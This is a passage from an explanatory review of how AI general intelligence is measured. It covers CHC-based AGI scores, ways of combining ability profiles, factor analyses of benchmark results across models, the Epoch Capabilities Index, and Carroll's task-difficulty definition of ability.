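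The choice of list matters about as much as the grading. If the list had followed Kyllonen's doubts and left out working memory, long-term storage, hearing and speed, GPT-5 would have 44 of the remaining 60 points, or 73 per cent.

### Which gaps have closed since 2025

On their project website, Hendrycks and colleagues give totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone updating the profile has to use results from other tests.

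The reasoning gap has closed. ARC-AGI-3, a test by the non-profit ARC Prize, puts a system in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, and the system has to discover both the rules and the goal. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.9 per cent and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the number of actions shows how much experience a system needs before it can solve the problem. The test requires working out hidden rules from feedback, which GPT-5 had failed to do on the card-sorting test. Nobody seems to have published Astra's result on the card-sorting test, but it would be very surprising if Astra failed.

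Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, but 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software. So a good part of the higher score depended on memory that the surrounding software provided.

There is no comparable evidence that the gap in long-term memory storage has closed. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) still listed a limit on learning among the weaknesses of current models. Hallucination was also still a problem that spring. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on its knowledge test but did worse than other leading models on hallucination. The evidence for images is indirect. Hendrycks and colleagues had blamed weak visual reasoning for AI agents' trouble with complex software, and Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. That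 score suggests progress, but the test does not measure mental folding or rotation.

Some of the most impressive progress would not affect the total, because the scale stops at the level of an educated adult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, but GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics. Giving GPT-5 full marks for reasoning as well would raise its total from 57 to 60.

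After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither named a test. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, had compared five families of AGI definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported a claim of this kind; the psychometric definition and those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The ARC-AGI-3 result could well change the verdict on learning efficiency, but it would not change the psychometric verdict while memory storage scores stay near zero.

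### Adding up a profile

Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest part, but they calculate a system's total score by adding its scores for each ability. They acknowledge that a system could therefore score 90 with no long-term memory, and they recommend reporting the score for each ability alongside the total.

An arithmetic mean lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. A geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, allows much less of this, and a harmonic mean allows even less. Suppose a system scores 90 per cent on nine abilities and its score on the tenth varies.

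| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 |
| 1 | 81.1 | 57 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 81.0 | 36 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 |

If the score for the tenth ability falls from 1 per cent to zero, the arithmetic mean drops by a tenth of a point, while the geometric mean drops from 57 to zero.

All three are cases of one formula, the generalized mean:

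$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The scores are $s_1$ to $s_n$. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score in the profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed averaging over the whole range from −1 to 1 instead of picking one value:

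$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\,dp$$

On this measure GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24. (Fourati worked from an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5.) The curve behind the average is flat for an even profile and drops steeply for an uneven one. GPT-5's curve falls from 58 at *p* = 1 to 50 at *p* = 0.5, 16 at *p* = 0 and zero at *p* = −0.5.

A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny floor, and the 16 depends on the size of that floor. With GPT-5's final profile, the geometric mean is 39 if the floor is 1 per cent, 24 if it is a hundredth of a per cent, and 15 if it is a millionth of a full score. The graders award whole points out of ten, so the test can't distinguish between these floors. If GPT-5 had earned one point for memory storage instead of zero, its total would have risen from 57 to 58 and its geometric mean to 49.

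Averaging over *p* reduces the problem but does not remove it. Fourati's external check is also weak. He notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results of about 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC test, and that GPT-4's 7 is close to the 6 per cent it scored on a hard reasoning benchmark. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, so with a harder or easier set of puzzles the same models could have had scores that did not match.

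Psychology supports the stricter means less strongly than Fourati says. Fourati's reason is that human abilities correlate and depend on one another. But standard IQ scores are built by adding up subtests, and positive correlations between abilities across people don't show that a weak ability lowers the others in one person. Process overlap theory does make a similar claim, but about the executive and specific processes within a single problem.

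The sensible rule for combining scores depends on what the system is for. A research assistant that has to work on a project for months needs reasoning and memory together, so its scores should be combined by something close to multiplication. A company that buys one system to translate letters, check sums and transcribe meetings can add the scores, because strength in one task is useful without the others. No value of *p* suits both uses, which is a good reason to publish the profile so that buyers can combine the scores themselves.

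### Weights and persistence

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes the equal weights and the single day of testing. He describes intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster, an idea from the philosophy of biology. Members of a species share many traits, and mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those traits together. Reynolds argues that intelligence likewise consists of a set of abilities plus whatever keeps them working together under strain. A test should therefore give more weight to abilities that support the others and check whether performance lasts.

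He gives the weight of each ability as a mixture:

$$w_i = \lambda\,\tilde{g}_i + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{s}_i$$

Here $\tilde{g}_i$ is the ability's loading on *g* among people and $\tilde{s}_i$ is a judgement of how many other abilities depend on it, each scaled to add up to 1 across the abilities. The value of *λ* lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so the human loadings get more weight than the judgements. His illustrative weights range from 14 per cent for reasoning to 6 per cent for speed.

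These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 64 and GPT-4's from 27 to 30 when applied to the published profiles. Reynolds's main complaint was that a system with no lasting memory should not get so much credit, but his weights cut memory storage from 10 per cent to 7, so the system loses less for lacking it. This happens because he relies on human loadings, which can't show the importance of something nearly everyone can do, such as remembering yesterday, and so are the wrong evidence for which abilities a machine needs. Reynolds calls the weights provisional and would revise them after experiments that impair one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the others, which would provide much better evidence.

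His proposals for testing persistence are more convincing. One index measures how much a system still knows of what it was taught after a delay, with no outside notes to consult. Another measures whether its errors become rarer when it can check its work. A third compares the ability profile before and after a disturbance, such as the removal of a search tool. If *r* is the average correlation between the two profiles, the index is

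$$\text{pCSI} = \frac{1+r}{2}$$

This third index can be badly misleading on its own. If all ten scores fell by half, the profile would keep its shape and the correlation would be 1, indicating perfect stability. Anyone who uses the index also has to report the drop in level.

### Comparing machines with actual people

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a human comparison group, which *A Definition of AGI* lacks. AI systems and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. A system's score on each ability would be the percentage of those people it outperforms, and the framework does not combine these scores into an overall total.

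The list draws on experimental psychology and neuroscience more than on factor analysis. It has eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. The list omits speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though Burnell and colleagues would still record it for every task.

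Few people are above the median on all ten faculties, although a system with those percentiles may sound like an average person. If every pair of faculties correlated 0.5 and scores followed the normal curve, only one person in eleven would score above the median on all ten. With uncorrelated faculties, it would be one in 1,024. Judging a machine by its weakest faculty therefore sets a higher standard than most of the comparison group could meet. That may be the right standard for the word "general", but a report should state that it is this high.

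So far the published profiles describe hypothetical systems, because hardly any tests exist for half the faculties on the list. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a $200,000 contest to build tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon, a winner of the executive-functions prize, describes how the entry came about.

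### Passing a human test by other means

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's objection is still the main one, and it takes new forms with language models. The simplest is that a model may have seen the questions in its training data. Kyllonen calls the human equivalent teaching to the test, and both show up as a score out of line with scores on related tests. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase the questions, and Burnell and colleagues want the questions kept private. Both remedies are sound, but they leave the harder problem that a system can answer a new question correctly without solving it the way a person does.

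In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like processes from human-level results. Their main case is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of one of the tasks, a two-step decision problem, without training them on it, and some fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. A good fit therefore doesn't require training on the task, and it doesn't show that a model works the way people do.

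The objection is more serious for some claims than for others. Burnell and colleagues say that their framework concerns what a system can do and not how, so they can count a correct answer even if the system's method is unlike a human's. Hendrycks and colleagues make the stronger claim that their battery tests whether AI systems have "the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have". Correct answers alone cannot establish that, however many there are.

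The difference affects what counts as memory. Many systems handle a long task by rereading everything that has happened so far, which a large context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) makes possible. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" that hides the lack of real storage. If only performance mattered, rereading would count as memory as long as it worked. The best argument against counting it is also about performance, because rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down over weeks of work. A test with a delof several weeks would show whether rereading is good enough, without anyone having to decide what real memory is.

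Human tests can also underrate a machine. GPT-4 scored zero for recognising missing letters in words. Language models receive text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, which makes the task difficult for reasons that have little to do with reading. Psychologists call this construct-irrelevant variance, and they make allowances for it when, for example, a blind person takes a test with diagrams. There is a more basic doubt about reaction time, which is of interest in people because it correlates with reasoning, but in a machine may reflect how many other customers are using the same computers. Buyers still care whether a job takes one minute or six hours, but as a feature of the service rather than a measure of the machine's ability.

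### A claim of incompatibility

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, concludes that CHC theory and language models are fundamentally incompatible. Reddy gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google questions on four CHC abilities and scored each answer twice, once by whether it exactly matched the expected answer and once by whether a language model judged that it contained the right idea. Across 1,800 answers, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.175.

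This design can't support the conclusion, because when two ways of marking the same answers disagree, at least one of them is poor, whatever theory the questions came from. An exact-match rule will fail a model that replies in a full sentence. In Reddy's own example, a correct answer about the capital of France scores zero for that reason.

The data also look faulty. Every model scored 100 per cent by exact match on the knowledge questions, but the judge gave the same answers between 25 and 62 per cent, even though an answer that exactly matches the right one must also contain the right idea. Reddy calculates that the perfect scores had a probability of about one in 10¹²⁰ and treats this as a refutation of human tests. The calculation assumes that the models were guessing, with an even chance of being right each time. A bug in the marking program is a much more likely explanation. The two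 sets of marks disagree less when the knowledge questions are excluded, and on fluid reasoning they correlated at 0.685.

The IQ scores have similar problems. The judge rated GPT-5 above Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities, yet GPT-5 received an IQ of 100 and Gemini received 121. A second method gives Gemini an IQ of 81. Converting a raw score to an IQ requires the average and spread of human scores on the same questions, and Reddy reports neither.

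Reddy may still be right that the human groupings don't carry over to machines. Other researchers have used factor analysis to check whether tests whose scores correlate in people also correlate across many AI systems.

### What a score on the list can support

Even a well-made profile leaves open what anyone may conclude from it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls an inference from tested cases to untested ones projectible if there is good reason to trust it. His main point is that two trustworthy inferences need not add up to a third:

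$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Warr(*C*) means that the evidence justifies inference *C*, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ means making inference $C_1$ and then $C_2$. Suppose a benchmark shows that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text. A law firm separately finds that its lawyers produce good memos with a search tool built on that model. Both findings can be sound without the first being a reason for the second, because the firm studied a different system on different tasks, with people correcting the output. Reynolds mentions vendors who advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how the tools were built. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of queries.

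An ability list can serve as a checklist, so that nobody declares a machine generally intelligent without testing, for example, its memory. CHC theory is well suited to this use because a century of research on people has identified most of the obvious abilities to test. The checklist is useful even if machines have no factors like those found in people.

Using the list to interpret scores takes more evidence. The same correct answers might reflect "legal reasoning" or only "answering questions about a supplied text". To find out which, an evaluator has to vary the task, for example by requiring the system to find the text itself, because correct answers to more questions of the same kind would fit both descriptions.

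Using scores to predict performance requires still more evidence, and a total is usually the wrong score to use. Two systems can both score 57 when one lacks memory and the other lacks vision, and a hospital that wants X-rays read needs to know which is which. It is mostly unknown whether the domain scores would predict how well a system reads X-rays or does any other real work. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect each of their ten faculties to matter in practice, but say that researchers still have to show this.

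## The structure of scores among AI systems, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have tested whether AI models' abilities group the way people's do by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests, then factor-analyzing the correlations between scores, as Carroll did. These samples are unusual because companies design the models, often release several closely related ones at once, and know many of the benchmarks in advance.

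### The first factor studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension accounted for the largest share of the common variance, 33 per cent, and correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, measured in parameters. They warned that other tasks might produce different factors.

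In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models and twelve tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives their mean correlation between tests as 0.73. Their general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. One narrower factor, for reading, writing and specialised knowledge, fitted acceptably alongside it. Reynolds notes that they could not make sense of a hierarchy with four narrower factors.

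Three factors and one factor are less contradictory than they look. In the 2023 data, comprehension correlated 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so Carroll would have factored again and probably put a general factor on top. (Three factors are too few to test whether it belongs there.)

In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had the more practical aim of predicting how models would do on other tasks, including ones where a model acts as an agent. They based their predictions on a few principal components of a table of scores, which are weighted sums of the benchmarks that capture as much variance as possible. Unlike factors, principal components include variance that is unique to one benchmark, so the percentages of variance explained by components and by factors aren't directly comparable.

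### One factor, by the stricter rule

The number of factors a study finds depends heavily on when the analyst stops extracting them. In 1965 John Horn, a prominent opponent of *g*, published one of the stricter stopping rules, called parallel analysis. The analyst generates many random datasets with the same number of test-takers and tests as the real one, and keeps a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in nearly all of them. Three analyses from 2026 used this rule, and each kept a single factor: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Zhu's *One Capability or Many*.

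| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Total variance in the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

In Zhu's data, the first component had as much variance as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, far above the threshold of 1.79 from random scores. The second had as much as 0.91 of a benchmark, well below its threshold of 1.57. But two of the three analyses took their scores from the same leaderboard, run by the company Artificial Analysis, so those two are not independent confirmations.

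Maimon and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. According to Zhu, they used a threshold for total variance together with Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that explains more variance than a single test. This rule is lenient when there are so few models relative to benchmarks, because random scores in a sample of the same size would also produce many factors that pass it.

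Raw correlations also leave little for broad factors to explain. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. Dividing 0.68 by 0.79 gives 0.86, the figure Spearman got for Latin and French. By this rough measure, the fields are about as distinct among AI models as those two languages were among his schoolboys.

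### What release date can do by itself

Suppose that five benchmarks have nothing in common except that newer models do better on all of them, because companies work on each one separately every year. Release date accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in each benchmark, so each correlates $\sqrt{0.6}$ with date, and any two benchmarks correlate

$$r = \sqrt{0.6} \times \sqrt{0.6} = 0.60$$

When all pairs of *k* tests correlate *r*, the first principal component's share of the total variance is

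$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k} = \frac{1 + (4 \times 0.60)}{5} = 0.68$$

That is more than *g* typically accounts for in people, though no model in the example has any general ability. Model size would also produce a general factor if bigger models scored higher on everything. Thurstone's trapezoids produced a size factor in the same way.

Real scores correlate more strongly than those in this example. In Krakauer's data, date accounts for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in each of five benchmarks. After he removed this trend, the remaining scores still correlated 0.71 on average, and the first component's share fell from 90 per cent to 77. If the remaining scores in the example also correlated 0.71, the raw correlation would be 0.60 + (0.40 × 0.71) = 0.88 and the first component's share would be 91 per cent, close to the 90 per cent he observed. So date inflates the general factor among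 these models, but the factor is still present when the effect of date is removed.

Other adjustments point the same way, but less precisely. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of model size from an older leaderboard, the mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Zhu adjusted for date, the first factor's share of the common variance in a three-factor solution fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The uncertainty range for this drop of about 15 points runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5.

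Adjusting for date also removes real progress, since newer models are better. It is like comparing children only with others of the same age. This suits someone who wants to know whether models that are good at coding *for their time* are also good at mathematics, and a buyer choosing among current models needs the same comparison. It can't explain why the whole field improves at everything together, and it doesn't remove any advantage that one company has over another in the same month, such as a bigger budget.

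### Relatives and shared training data

Leaderboards often list one model several times, with different amounts of reasoning allowed. Suppose a table's 100 rows are ten near-identical versions of each of ten models. Two unrelated benchmarks would then show chance correlations of around 0.33, as in any sample of ten, rather than the 0.10 expected from 100 independent models. Parallel analysis assumes that all 100 rows are independent, so it would accept factors that reflect only the peculiarities of one model family.

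However, near-copies don't explain the general factor. When Zhu kept only one row for each base model, the first factor's share of the common variance rose to 90.2 per cent. This check doesn't account for subtler links between models, such as two companies training on each other's outputs or successive models being built with the same recipe.

Krakauer lists overlapping training data as another possible source of the correlations. Overlap alone can't explain them, because something that every model has to the same degree produces no differences in scores. Models would have to differ in how much they absorbed from the shared data, or in how much of it resembled the tests. A company that collects practice material for every well-known benchmark will raise all its scores, and a factor analysis can't separate that effect from general ability.

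### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with both problems by estimating one capability $C_m$ for each model, and a difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

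A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 88 per cent on X and 50 per cent on Y, so Y is 2 units harder. Model B was not tested on X but scores 88 per cent on Y, which puts it 2 units above A, so it should score about 98 per cent on X. Ho and colleagues linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks in this way, using 1,324 scores.

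Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The version it described in mid-2026 used 41 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This equivalence depends on the assumed shape of the curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) compares the index with IQ, whose intervals also come from modelling assumptions.

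The index assumes a single dimension, so it can't be used to discover one, but its errors show how much the assumption misses. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves account for 81 per cent of the variance on average. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) contains a similar one-dimensional scale for 733 model versions and 40 measures, in which observed and fitted scores had a median correlation of 0.88. One number per model clearly summarises these tables well, but much of what it reflects is the progress of the field. The example with release date shows how much that progress can contribute to the fit of a single dimension.

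### Benchmarks that reach their ceiling

Scores bunch together near 0 and 100 per cent, which can make one ability look like two. For example, suppose five imaginary models are tested on two benchmarks that depend on exactly the same capability. Both benchmarks have a slope of 2, and their difficulties are 0 and 4.

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.03% |
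| 1 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 12% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 50% |

The two benchmarks rank the models identically, but their scores correlate at only 0.44 because the easy benchmark separates the weak models and the hard one separates the strong. Several benchmarks of each kind would therefore produce separate "easy" and "hard" factors, as pass-or-fail items can. Zhu's results fit this explanation, since the first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the common variance when he used raw scores, 94.5 per cent when he used ranks, and 91.8 per cent when he used a transformation that stretches out the ends of the scale.

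Krakauer's main evidence for specialisation is open to the same objection. After removing the first component, he found that grade-school arithmetic went with writing short programs, and competition mathematics with graduate-level science. He calls these groups execution and reasoning, but they are also the easier tests and the harder ones. He also found that most of the leftover correlations were negative, and concluded that models gain one ability at the expense of another. Yet if five benchmarks load equally on a component, what is left of each model's scores after removing it must add up to zero, which forces the average leftover correlation to about

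$$-\frac{1}{5-1} = -0.25$$

Krakauer's average was −0.24. The trade-offs may exist, but that average is what arithmetic would produce without them.

Ceiling effects are also a problem for the Epoch index. In November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) moved the index to a statistical model with better estimates of uncertainty. Within two weeks, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) pointed out that the results depend on how perfect scores are handled. The curve relating capability to score reaches 100 per cent only at infinite capability, so the analyst has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. With a slope of 1, choosing 99 per cent puts the AI system 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while choosing 99.9 per cent puts it 6.9 units above.

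### Evidence for a second dimension

The better evidence comes from models that score above their own general level in some fields and below it in others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

Greg Burnham found the same pattern in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, the first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The second component was only borderline by Horn's rule. Models that scored high on it tended to be strong at agentic tasks and weak in vision and mathematics, and Burnham called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models.

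Burnham used the finding to compare two explanations of the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to raise each one. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. He took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

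The contingent world resembles Carroll's worry about common learnings, with AI companies in the place of schools. Researchers who study machines have an advantage here because they can train copies of one model on a single field, such as coding, and measure how much the copies' other scores rise. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that developers have not prepared for, but it is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret.

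Zhu looked for extra dimensions in scores on twelve benchmarks. Four of them imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of tools, but these four did not form a factor of their own. He then hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. This improvement was small but unlikely to be chance, and it also appeared for the other eight benchmarks. It disappeared when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted worse. The scores therefore seem to have more than one dimension, though not an "economic" one.

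*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fits four dimensions, which predicted held-out scores much better than one did. But the sample included groups of people alongside the models, and people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. Some of the gain must come from that contrast, which is little evidence of how models differ from one another. Only 6 per cent of the table of scores was filled. The fits settled on one set of axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new release in a family probably improves on the last.

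### Carroll's broad abilities and the factors in machines

The table compares the dimensions from these studies with the human broad abilities. The matches are judgements based on the content of the tasks, since no study has tested them statistically.

| Dimension among AI systems | Source | Nearest human broad ability |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Burnell, Hao and colleagues | Crystallized ability |
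| Reasoning | Burnell, Hao and colleagues | Fluid ability |
| Language modelling | Burnell, Hao and colleagues | None |
| Reading, writing and specialised knowledge | Ilić and Gignac | Crystallized ability |
| Claudiness | Epoch AI | None |
| Abstract puzzles | *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* | Fluid ability and visual perception |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* | Crystallized ability, with some fluid |
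| Agentic tasks | *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* | None |
| Older question-answering tests | *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* | None |

A split similar to the one between knowledge and reasoning recurs, but there is no stronger evidence for Carroll's second stratum. Several dimensions have no human counterpart. One groups older tests, and the benchmarks that measure it most purely have no scores from any model later than mid-2024, so it seems to reflect when people stopped running those tests. Ilić and Gignac interpret even the general factor as closer to achievement, or crystallized ability, than to intelligence.

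The missing abilities prove little, because these batteries consist mostly of tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning in text. An analyst can't find an auditory factor without several tests of hearing. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because requiring it would have reduced his sample from 96 models to at most 66. Carroll found his eight broad abilities in batteries that tested a much wider range of skills, so no study has yet fairly tested whether AI scores have the same structure.

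If a wide battery reproduced Carroll's broad factors, that would justify using the human groupings to summarise differences among the models tested, and it would make a domain score more than a convenient label. It would not show that models solve the tasks as people do. The factors could instead arise because models learn from human writing, and because developers and benchmark designers sort their work under human headings such as "maths" and "reading", so that a company that invests in one heading raises the scores under it together. A factor among models also need not correspond to any part of a single model, just as a factor among people need not correspond to any part of a single person.

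### Whether the structure lasts

Human factor structure changes slowly, if at all, while the population of AI models turns over almost completely in two years. Krakauer divided his models by period and reported the first component's share of the variance in scores on four benchmarks. The share was 92 per cent for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent for the next seven, and 64 per cent for four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. He calls this decline the fall of *G* and attributes it to companies specialising.

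The samples are too small to establish a fall. In Krakauer's simulations, random scores for seven models reach a share of 64 per cent about one time in twenty, and random scores for four models would reach it more often. Scores on two of the four benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then. Models from a single period also differ less in ability, which lowers correlations, as Spearman said of the Columbia students.

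Zhu's snapshot from July 2026 contains many reasoning models and newer, harder benchmarks, and all the benchmarks still correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. A general factor therefore still appears, even though the models and most of the tests in which researchers first found it have been replaced. It is hard to tell whether this is the same factor. Johnson and Bouchard could compare *g* across three test batteries because the same people took all of them, but hardly any AI model has been tested on both the benchmarks of 2023 and those of 2026.

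## Abilities defined by task difficulty, from Carroll's 1987 curves to AI demand scales

A factor found among AI models depends on which models were tested, so it may not hold for later ones. Carroll also tried describing abilities by relating a person's chance of success to the difficulty of each task, then looking for what made the tasks hard. ADeLe, a recent method for evaluating language models, works in much the same way.

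### Carroll's definition of an ability

Carroll set out the approach in a chapter of the 1987 volume edited by Ronning and colleagues. He thought psychologists had never properly defined "ability", and he found that his dictionary defined "ability" and "able" in terms of each other. His own definition starts with a set of tasks that vary in difficulty. If each person's chance of success falls steadily as the tasks get harder, and people differ in the difficulty at which it falls, the tasks measure an ability. The features that make the tasks harder define that ability.

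Part of this dates from the 1930s, when the Scottish psychologist David Walker called a test "unig" if people who pass a hard item also pass the easier ones, and "hig", from "higgledy-piggledy", if they don't. Carroll replaced passing and failing with probabilities, so an occasional slip would not count against an ability.

His main example was the pitch test that Guilford had wrongly split into three abilities. Carroll had results from 1,082 college students on its 100 pairs of tones, ten at each of ten pitch differences from 30 hertz down to half a hertz. He divided the students into ten groups by total score and plotted each group's success against the logarithm of the pitch difference. Guessing "higher" or "lower" gives 50 per cent, so he set the threshold at 75 per cent, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The top group reached it at a difference of about 1.25 hertz, while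 the bottom group needed about 20 hertz.

All the curves were about equally steep. Carroll estimated that one standard deviation of the curve covered 0.25 units on the logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are to base 10, a difference of 5 hertz is 2.4 standard deviations above the top group's threshold and 2.4 below the bottom group's. The top group should then be right more than 99 per cent of the time, and the bottom group should be guessing.

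Carroll's other data set came from colleagues who had asked 119 tenth-grade pupils to count the blocks in drawings of piles. Success again fell steadily from the easy items to the hard ones. Carroll looked through the items and found that difficulty depended mostly on how many blocks were hidden behind others. It also depended on symmetry, meaning how far a pupil could use arithmetic, such as 3 × 3, instead of counting one by one. He illustrated this with four items and the share of pupils who got each one right.

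| | Little symmetry | High symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Few or no hidden blocks | 100% | 71% |
| Many hidden blocks | 39% | 19% |

Carroll concluded that the test mainly measures the ability to visualise hidden blocks, with some arithmetic mixed in. He suggested that a purer test would avoid symmetrical piles.

The pitch data are better evidence than the block test because a difference in hertz does not depend on who is listening. In the block test, an item's difficulty was the share of these pupils who failed it, and Carroll grouped the pupils by their scores on the same items. Using one set of answers to sort both pupils and items almost guarantees orderly curves. The more informative result is that two visible features of the drawings largely explained which items were hard.

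### The person characteristic function

Carroll called such a curve a person characteristic function. He borrowed its formula from item response theory, the branch of test theory that models the chance of a right answer:

$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-1.7a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of success, *θ* is the person's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task and *a* is the steepness of the curve. The parameter *c* is the probability that somebody with no ability succeeds, usually by guessing. When ability equals difficulty, *p* is halfway between *c* and 1, which for the pitch test is the 75 per cent threshold.

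For a question with five options, *c* is 0.2. If *a* is 1, two people with abilities of 0 and 1 would have these chances of success.

| Difficulty *b* | Ability 0 | Ability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 97% |
| 0 | 60% | 88% |
| 1 | 32% | 60% |

Carroll read down a column of the table, as Charles Mosier had done in 1941, to see how one person's performance changes as tasks get harder. Test designers normally read across a row, to see how well one item separates people. The arithmetic is the same, but reading down a column leads researchers to ask why the later tasks are harder. It also gives a natural measure of learning, since a pupil who moved from the left column to the right after a course would have gained one unit of ability.

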